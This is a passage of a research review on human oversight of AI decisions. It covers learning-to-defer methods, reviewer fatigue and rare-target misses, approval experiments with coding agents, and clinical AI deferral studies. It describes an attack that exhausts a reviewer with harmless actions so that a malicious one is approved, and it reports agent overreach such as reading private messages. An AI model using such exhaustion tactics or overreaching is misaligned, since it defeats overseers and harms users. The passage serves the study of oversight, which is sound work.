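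Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume a fixed reviewer, on four image datasets. In their plots, FALCON was the most accurate at every coverage level. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over coverage levels from 0 to 100%. Each method was either trained on the reviewer's exact fatigue pattern or tested without having been trained on it.

| Reviewer | Best fixed-reviewer method, known pattern | FALCON, known pattern | Best fixed-reviewer method, new pattern | FALCON, new pattern |
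|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1 | 76.9 | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.5 | 71.7 |

When the reviewer's pattern was known, FALCON led by less than one point with a reviewer who stayed accurate and by five points with one who tired rapidly. On the other three sets of pictures, where the reviewers' patterns varied, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

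The size of these gains depends on how accurate the model is compared with a tired human. The CIFAR-100 model was right 65% of the time. The simulated reviewers started at 70 to 90% but could fall to 40 to 50%, so they began the session more accurate than the model and could end it less accurate. When a reviewer stayed accurate, combining human and machine decisions was no better than using one of them alone.

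Zhang and colleagues also simulated a decline in reviewer performance taken from a study of people reading mammograms, and FALCON again did best. But the simulated reviewer was as likely to make errors on easy pictures as on hard ones, found every case equally tiring, and did not recover between sessions.

### Following the reviewer's recent answers

FALCON tracks how much work the reviewer has done, while *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a rule based on how accurate the reviewer has been. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next, receives each input along with whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. The rule doesn't require accuracy to follow a particular curve, so it can in principle detect when a reviewer's accuracy recovers after a break.

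They tested it on CIFAR-10 with reviewers modelled on three real crowdworkers, each of whom had labelled 200 pictures in one sitting. The table shows the whole system's accuracy in per cent.

| Crowdworker's pattern | Fixed-reviewer rule | History-based rule | Same rule without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
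| Gradual decline in the second half | 93.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the crowdworkers' actual answers, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The rule also did better than a fixed-reviewer rule on chest X-rays and abusive tweets.

The last column shows that feedback added little. When the reviewer followed the same pattern in training and testing, the rule could learn when in the session the decline usually came. Feedback helped more when the reviewer departed from the pattern, but it added only about 0.6 points even when the reviewer's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points.

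The feedback may also be hard to get. Someone has to check whether the reviewer was right, which is possible only for cases the system deferred. If the system stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no evidence that the reviewer has rested. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional queries to test for this.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, build such checks into an algorithm for reviewers who come and go and whose accuracy changes. With a small probability, it picks at random among all the possible answers and all the reviewers on duty. Its regret grows as T^(2/3) over T steps, so over a million steps the average loss per step is about 1%, multiplied by factors that grow with the number of options. Because the random choices include answers, the company's system would occasionally allow or block an action by chance, which is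 hard to accept if the action could delete a database.

The drift in these experiments is also unusually large. Only 18 of the 2,571 crowdworkers in the data became more than 10 points less accurate in the second half of their session, and Mou and colleagues chose their three workers from those 18. For the X-rays, they took the pattern of decline from a study of hospital residents' reports and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change who should decide, so they amplified it and described the amplified version as a stress test. If real radiologists vary as little as in the original curve, tracking their fatigue would gain almost nothing on this task.

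### When more queries let more harm through

Turan applied the idea of a tiring reviewer to the 125 labelled actions of a coding agent. A language model gave most of the actions a risk score, simple rules scored the clear cases, and the system sent every action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

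C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews. Turan varied the threshold and recorded how much danger got through, either because the system never asked or because the reviewer approved it.

| Capacity | Best query rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when asking about everything |
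|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety therefore follows an inverted U, improving as the query rate rises from zero and declining after a peak. With a capacity of 25, an extra query early in the session moves about 40 later reviews one place further down the fatigue slope. Each loses two points, for a total loss of 0.8 of a perfect review. That loss is justified if the query concerns an action that is probably dangerous, but not if the action is harmless.

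Even the best rate produces 80 queries, more than three times what this reviewer can handle reliably. Of the 125 actions, 83 counted as dangerous because they needed at least a human's approval, and the language model could not sort the actions well enough to let many through safely.

The curve would not bend downwards if the system chose its queries at random. Even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, so each additional query would raise the expected number caught. Asking fewer questions helps in this simulation only because most of the actions that the risk scores exclude are harmless. A system that asks only about unfamiliar inputs would get the same benefit only if its novelty scores correlated with danger.

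An attacker can also wear out the reviewer deliberately. Turan simulated an attacker who hides a single malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. A cautious system that queries 88% of routine actions uses up the reviewer's 25 reliable reviews after about 28 harmless actions. After 50, the malicious action gets through 40% of the time, eventually rising to 80%. A system that queries only 26% of routine actions blocks the attack until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions, but after about 250 it does no better than the cautious system. Raising the threshold for queries forces the attacker to send more harmless actions, which may matter little if the attacker can generate them automatically.

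Turan says that the inverted U follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The simulation does show that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, and the trigger sorts cases reasonably well, asking about every case can be worse than asking about fewer. This is useful because many people would expect more human review to be at least as safe.

Turan's formula doesn't specify the reviewer's capacity, and the answer for any real system depends heavily on it. Suppose the company's reviewer follows the formula through the 208 queries of an ordinary day. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 37% of the flagged harmful actions on average, or about three of the day's eight. With a capacity of 200, the reviewer catches more than 99%. The formula is equally plausible with either number, so the company would have to measure its own reviewers to find out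 which is closer.

The simulated fatigue curves may also have the wrong shape. Turan's simulated reviewer never recovers, while one of Mou and colleagues' crowdworkers fell to about 15% accuracy for some 20 pictures and then returned to normal. In all of these simulations, a review is equally tiring whether the previous hundred cases contained fifty problems or none.

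## Experiments with human reviewers

Experiments with people point to two separate reasons why reviewers miss problems. The first is that they get too many queries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The second is that few of the queries contain real problems. Someone who has seen only harmless requests all morning expects the next one to be harmless, and may miss a dangerous one even if there were few requests.

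A lower query rate reduces fatigue, but it doesn't always raise the share of queries that involve harmful actions. If a better trigger halves the company's false alarms, its reviewer gets 108 queries a day instead of 208, and that share rises from 3.8% to 7.4%. If the company instead gives the agent half as much work, the reviewer gets 104 queries, but the share stays at 3.8%. A safer agent can even make the reviewer's job harder. If the agent took one harmful action a day instead of ten, the reviewer would still get about 200 queries, and only 0.4% of them would involve harmful actions.

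### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied rarity mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture and say whether it is there. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often a target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that their participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this rise in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

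Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. The screening service had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than they did.

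The rarity of each kind of target also matters. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if a novelty trigger sends a reviewer many real problems, the reviewer might therefore miss many of them, because each could be of a kind the reviewer has hardly ever seen.

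### Higher standards or weaker perception

People might miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, or because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Suppose the reviewer's impression of how dangerous each request is can be expressed as a number. The numbers for harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those for harmful requests follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer rejects any request whose number is above a threshold, called the *criterion*. The distance between the two centres is the reviewer's *sensitivity*.

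| Reviewer | Criterion | Sensitivity | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 2 | 7% | 31% |
| After a shift in criterion | 1.5 | 2 | 31% | 7% |
| After a loss of sensitivity | 0.5 | 1 | 31% | 31% |

Both changes raise misses by the same amount, but only the shift in criterion reduces false alarms.

Most of the evidence favours a shift in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons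 had usable data.

A higher criterion can be sensible when harmful requests are rare. If 1% of requests are harmful and the reviewer in the table wants to make as few errors as possible, the best criterion is 3.3, at which the reviewer lets through 90% of the harmful requests. But minimizing the number of errors means counting a missed harm and a needless refusal as equally bad. At the company, a missed harm costs $1,000 and a needless refusal costs $20, and 3.8% of queries are harmful. The best criterion there is about 0.65, at which the reviewer lets through only 9% of the harmful queries. A remedy that lowers the criterion can therefore be worthwhile even if it causes more false alarms.

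Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. They suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect in jobs without such feedback. A person who reviews an agent's actions may be somewhere in between, since an approval that causes no visible damage seems to confirm that the action was safe.

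Another explanation is that people stop thinking about the task. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering explained detection so well that adding the target's rarity to the statistical model did not improve it. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect. Their account doesn't explain why rarity was clearly associated with more mind wandering only on searches that contained a target, since people couldn't know beforehand which searches those were.

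*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare and miss some as a result, but can correct many of these misses if given the chance. For an agent, the equivalent would be a short delay between approval and execution, during which the reviewer can change their mind.

### Remedies for rarity

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven methods in 2007, including forced delays before responding and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. Researchers have since tried splitting each display into two parts, filming the participants, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they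 had not looked at, but none of these reduced the effect. The evidence on having two people check each picture is mixed.

Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation. They showed 500 mammograms, 4% of which showed a cancer, to three groups of 20 people without medical training. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with a cancer from those without did not change significantly. Telling another group that it was better than average had no effect. When they gave false feedback about both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. A signed pledge to do one's best helped in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers. Emphasising the medical importance of the task reduced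 missed cancers.

Planted targets had a more promising effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, gave students 250 letter searches, 10% of which contained a target. Some students also got 50 extra searches mixed in with these, each containing a target and followed by feedback. These students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the planted targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not essential. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

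The company could also plant known bad actions among its queries, but reviewing them takes time. Becker and colleagues raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25%, the company would have to add 59 planted actions to its 208 daily queries, and its reviewer can answer only 240 of the resulting 267. In 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reported that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram, so a second reviewer may be as good a use of the time.

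Planted cases have a further weakness when novelty triggers the queries. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for both a T and an O, and the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking indicated that the students had learned to look towards shapes resembling those targets. The company can plant only the kinds of harm it already knows about, so the practice might not help its reviewer recognise a new kind.

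### The vigilance decrement

Detection can also fall as a task goes on, even if targets become no rarer. This is the *vigilance decrement*, which Mackworth first demonstrated in a major laboratory study in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a break, a telephone call or feedback could reduce or remove it in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to pay attention could not. Researchers still dispute its cause. Some early work suggested that the criterion rises when events are slow and that sensitivity falls when they are fast, but recent critics doubt the loss of sensitivity and suggest that people may just stop attending. In a recent experiment, reported in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity did fall within 18 minutes, by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by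 0.40 with it. These results may not transfer fully to reviewers of AI systems. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a screening image stays visible until the reader moves on, and a permission request usually does too.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on people approving an AI agent's actions. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it acts. In auto mode, a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

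Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

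The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures imply the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using the testers as a second check would have caught few additional commands. They rejected only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so sending them all 116 would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

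Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but the rarity of dangerous commands could produce the same pattern, because a tester who had seen 50 routine requests had more reason to expect another. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been people who approved quickly from the start. The decline explains only a small part of the problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything at first.

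If the company's reviewer caught only 13.6% of flagged harmful actions, they would stop about 1.1 of the 8 each day. Queries and harm would then cost about $9,330 a day, compared with $10,000 if the agent never asked. At a 5% catch rate, the daily cost would be $10,016, so the company would do slightly better without the reviewer.

Real developers may be more careful than these testers, who were not protecting their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the testers knew that someone was watching, and their results are consistent with the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports among its users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they meet such commands regularly or learn from a mistake.

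Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. It chose clearly dangerous commands, which may suit a classifier built to block destructive actions. It did not report how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers rejected in the experiment. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands, so catch rates alone can't show which reviewer is better. But even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch 54%, well below the classifier's 89%.

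The experiment compared a person who saw every request with a classifier that did the same. It did not test whether people do better when a classifier passes them only the suspicious requests.

### Permission rules written in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing this. It analysed data from 113 people from outside the software industry, each of whom supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

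One group approved or denied all 18 actions. In a second group, a language model had already allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. People in the third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

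| Design | Queries per person | Share of queries that were overreach | Overreach queries denied | All overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 39% | 60% | 60% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 70% | 54% | 54% |
| User-written rules | 10.9 | 52% | 33% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which means it let through about 1.4 more overreach actions per person. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the screening model (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let through nearly all the required actions. Writing rules reduced the number of queries but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent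 on the rules.

Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, people approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without affecting any required one. When the assistant then asked to read private messages, 74% of those asked approved, compared with 35% in the group that was asked about every action.

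We can't tell from Yan's design why people with rules approved more. Perhaps the rules made them feel the system was already protecting them, but participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. The comparison of approval rates also includes only people who had chosen "ask", who may differ from those who chose "never".

The assignment was not fully random either, because Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited more for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. All 31 people in the rules group who got a query about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved it, and many users would welcome such a call. The blocking rate therefore measures how well people kept the assistant to its assigned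 tasks, which is not quite the same as preventing damage.

The screening model made queries fewer and better targeted, yet its group denied a slightly smaller share of the overreach than the group that saw everything. This is only weak evidence against better triggers, because overreach was common in every group and people spent less than two and a half minutes on average supervising the assistant. The experiment therefore barely tested the effects of rare overreach or reviewer fatigue.

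### What to tell the reviewer

The message shown with a query can also affect the answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs from the Serengeti, all of which a model had deferred. With each photograph, participants saw the model's prediction, a note that it had deferred, both, or neither.

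People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message led people to expect a hard picture and concentrate more. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over pictures with and without the deferral message.

Showing people the model's prediction did harm because people and the model tended to find the same pictures difficult. Without any message, people agreed with the model on 70% of the pictures it had got right, so a correct prediction could improve few of their answers. They agreed on only 45% of the pictures it had got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead them more often. Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong.

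By these figures, showing the prediction would improve accuracy if the model were right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. Bondi and colleagues had picked the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. It was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred, so showing its predictions across all of them would have done less harm than in the experiment. This dependence on the model's accuracy may help explain why *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) found the opposite in a pilot study, where guidance from a language model on difficult cases improved every participant's accuracy. Participants often reached the right answer even when the model was wrong.

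Telling people that the model has deferred can have side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each of which required its own treatment. The clinicians first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. One group saw all the predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones, which included every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

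The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions on the conditions with marked predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments withheld | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A note that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The note prevented the extra unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused. But clinicians still withheld more needed treatments than they had without AI, and in respiratory failure that can be the more dangerous error. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had first confirmed that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have given more weight to conditions for which they saw a prediction.

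Withheld treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 among those who had. Experience may therefore help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. All the cases without AI came first, so some of the difference between conditions could come from practice or tiredness.

The note in both experiments gave no reason for the deferral. Clinicians might respond differently if they learned that a patient was unlike any in the training data, because they would have less reason to take the deferral as reassurance.

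The result also creates a problem for systems that learn when to defer, because their designers usually train them on decisions people made without knowing that a model had deferred the case to them. A system trained on these clinicians' unaided decisions would predict that they withhold 31% of needed treatments on the deferred conditions, but they actually withheld 42%.

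## Clinical studies of AI that passes some cases to doctors

Clinical studies can follow patients after a decision, so they can measure harm as well as mistakes. Breast screening is well suited to this because a missed cancer often becomes noticeable within a few years. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final scheduled screening. Some of these cancers grow after the screening, but counting them still gives a rough number of missed cases. The company in the earlier example could get such a count only by checking unflagged actions at random.

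The AI systems in these studies refer cases that look uncertain or risky to doctors, but none checks whether a scan is unlike its training data. If an AI confidently misread images from a new type of scanner, it would not refer them to a doctor. Good results therefore support asking about uncertain or risky cases, but don't show whether asking about unfamiliar ones would protect patients. Doctors also read at least about a third of the cases in every study, so the studies don't show what happens when queries become rare.

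### Replaying old mammograms

The easiest way to test a deferral rule is to run it on old scans and compare its decisions with the recorded diagnoses. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, is an early example. It presents CoDoC, a system designed to work with an existing diagnostic AI. CoDoC learns from past cases at which scores the AI was more reliable than the clinicians, and passes cases with other scores to them. This is a form of learning to defer that uses only the AI's score as input. Compared with the British practice of having two people read each mammogram, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. No patient's care depended on CoDoC's decisions, and Google DeepMind (2023), which developed it with Google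 Research, called the medical setting hypothetical.

In a later Dutch study, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the AI gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability was. If the uncertainty was low, the AI decided alone whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The uncertainty measure was the entropy of the score for the most suspicious region, which is highest when the score is near the middle of its range. For a yes-or-no question, entropy puts cases in the same order as plain confidence, so this method is similar to Chow's rule.

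Sarah Verboom and her colleagues used 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women. They set the thresholds on half of the women and tested the rule on the other half. The AI was confident about 38% of the mammograms. The table shows what the results imply for 10,000 mammograms.

| | Two radiologists read everything | AI decides when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 20,000 | 12,380 |
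| Women recalled | 239 | 236 |
| Cancers detected | 67 | 66 |

The AI would have made about 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist.

Cancer was about as common among the cases the AI kept (9.8 per 1,000 mammograms) as among those it passed to doctors (8.6 per 1,000), and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the cases it kept were easier to judge. The AI's AUROC for telling cancer from no cancer was 96% on those cases and 87% on the rest, so selective risk was lower than the AI's overall error rate.

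The rule would have missed only one cancer that the radiologists had found. The patient was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. The AI gave her mammogram a cancer score of 30, which was too low for a recall, and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as confident. The first radiologist also saw nothing wrong, but the second saw something suspicious, and a further review led to the patient's recall. Two other women had invasive cancers with scores of 40 and 44, also too low for a recall, but their uncertainty was 0.86 and 0.98, so the rule would have sent both mammograms to radiologists.

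The AI was more often uncertain about mammograms of younger women with dense breasts, which suggests the trigger was responding to ambiguity in familiar kinds of image. All the mammograms came from one screening programme in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, and the half used for testing resembled the half used to set the thresholds. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in countries like the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

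### What a replay leaves out

A replay has to reuse decisions that radiologists made under the old system. In the Dutch study, the radiologists had read the uncertain mammograms mixed in with the clear ones. Under the new rule, they would see only the uncertain ones and would know that the AI had not been able to decide. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues withheld more treatments when told this about a case, so radiologists might read the same images differently. Cancer would be about as rare as before, with 8.6 cancers per 1,000 deferred cases compared with about 9 per 1,000 in the full set.

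The records also don't show who was right in every disagreement. Suppose the AI would have recalled a woman whom both radiologists cleared. She had no biopsy, so if she had a slow-growing cancer that did not show up during the follow-up, the replay counts the AI's correct recall as a false alarm and makes the AI look less accurate than it is.

The saving in work may also be smaller than it looks. If an uncertain mammogram takes 50% longer to read than a clear one, removing the clearest 38% saves only 29% of the radiologists' time. Verboom wanted a prospective trial to find out how much reading time the rule would save. In such a trial, radiologists read the cases that the AI sends them, and women recalled because of the AI get further tests.

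### The MASAI trial

The largest such trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish national screening programme to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

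A human therefore read every mammogram, so coverage, in the sense used for the other systems, was zero. The AI decided only how many readings each mammogram got. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload still fell by 44%. If ordinary reading takes exactly two readings per woman, that leaves an average of 1.12, so about one mammogram in eight got a second reading.

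Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared.

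| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, though many news reports said it had cut them by 12%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. This is a strong result for a change that removed nearly half the reading work.

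The gain in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. Based on the rates, the AI group had about 74 more cancers found at screening than the other group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because assignment was random, the two groups likely started with similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have gone undetected for at least two years without AI. Some might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the extra detection was mostly beneficial, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A longer follow-up comparing later cancers and deaths in the two groups could settle whether it was.

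The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, because no group received the marks on suspicious areas without it. Those marks could have helped radiologists even if two of them had still read every mammogram. The trial's success is therefore weak evidence about any particular trigger.

### Letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms

Between 2022 and 2024, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a system that came closer to acting alone, in a Spanish study of 31,301 women. The AI declared low-risk mammograms normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, while recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%.

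About seven more women were called back for each additional cancer detected. The recall rate failed the study's test for being no worse than ordinary screening, according to the abstract reproduced by Institut national du cancer (2026), although Allegretto reports that it passed. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammography, but neither changed much with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

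The Spanish procedure referred mammograms to radiologists based on risk, so the AI never recalled a woman without a radiologist's opinion, whereas the Dutch rule would have allowed it to. In exchange, the Spanish radiologists had to read every clearly suspicious mammogram, even if the AI was already sure about it. Verboom suggested a similar compromise, in which radiologists would review the AI's recalls as well as its uncertain cases, because most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

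### Bainbridge's argument about rare practice

These studies measured doctors who had learned their skills by reading every case. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can weaken the skills it still depends on. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. Unusual conditions demand more skill than normal running, but an operator who rarely runs the process by hand gets slower and less accurate at it and gradually forgets how it behaves.

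Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She warned that the first operators of an automated plant have skills from running it by hand, which their successors will lack. A scheme could therefore work well for a decade and then get worse as its experienced reviewers retire.

Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 mammograms a year, of which 90 show cancer. If an AI read 95% of them instead and cancer was equally common in the rest, the radiologist would read 500 mammograms a year and see four or five cancers. All 500 would be cases that were difficult for the AI. A new radiologist would need about 20 years at that rate to see as many cancers as a colleague now sees in one.

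### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

The best-known clinical evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

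Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

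The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas just because they were busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

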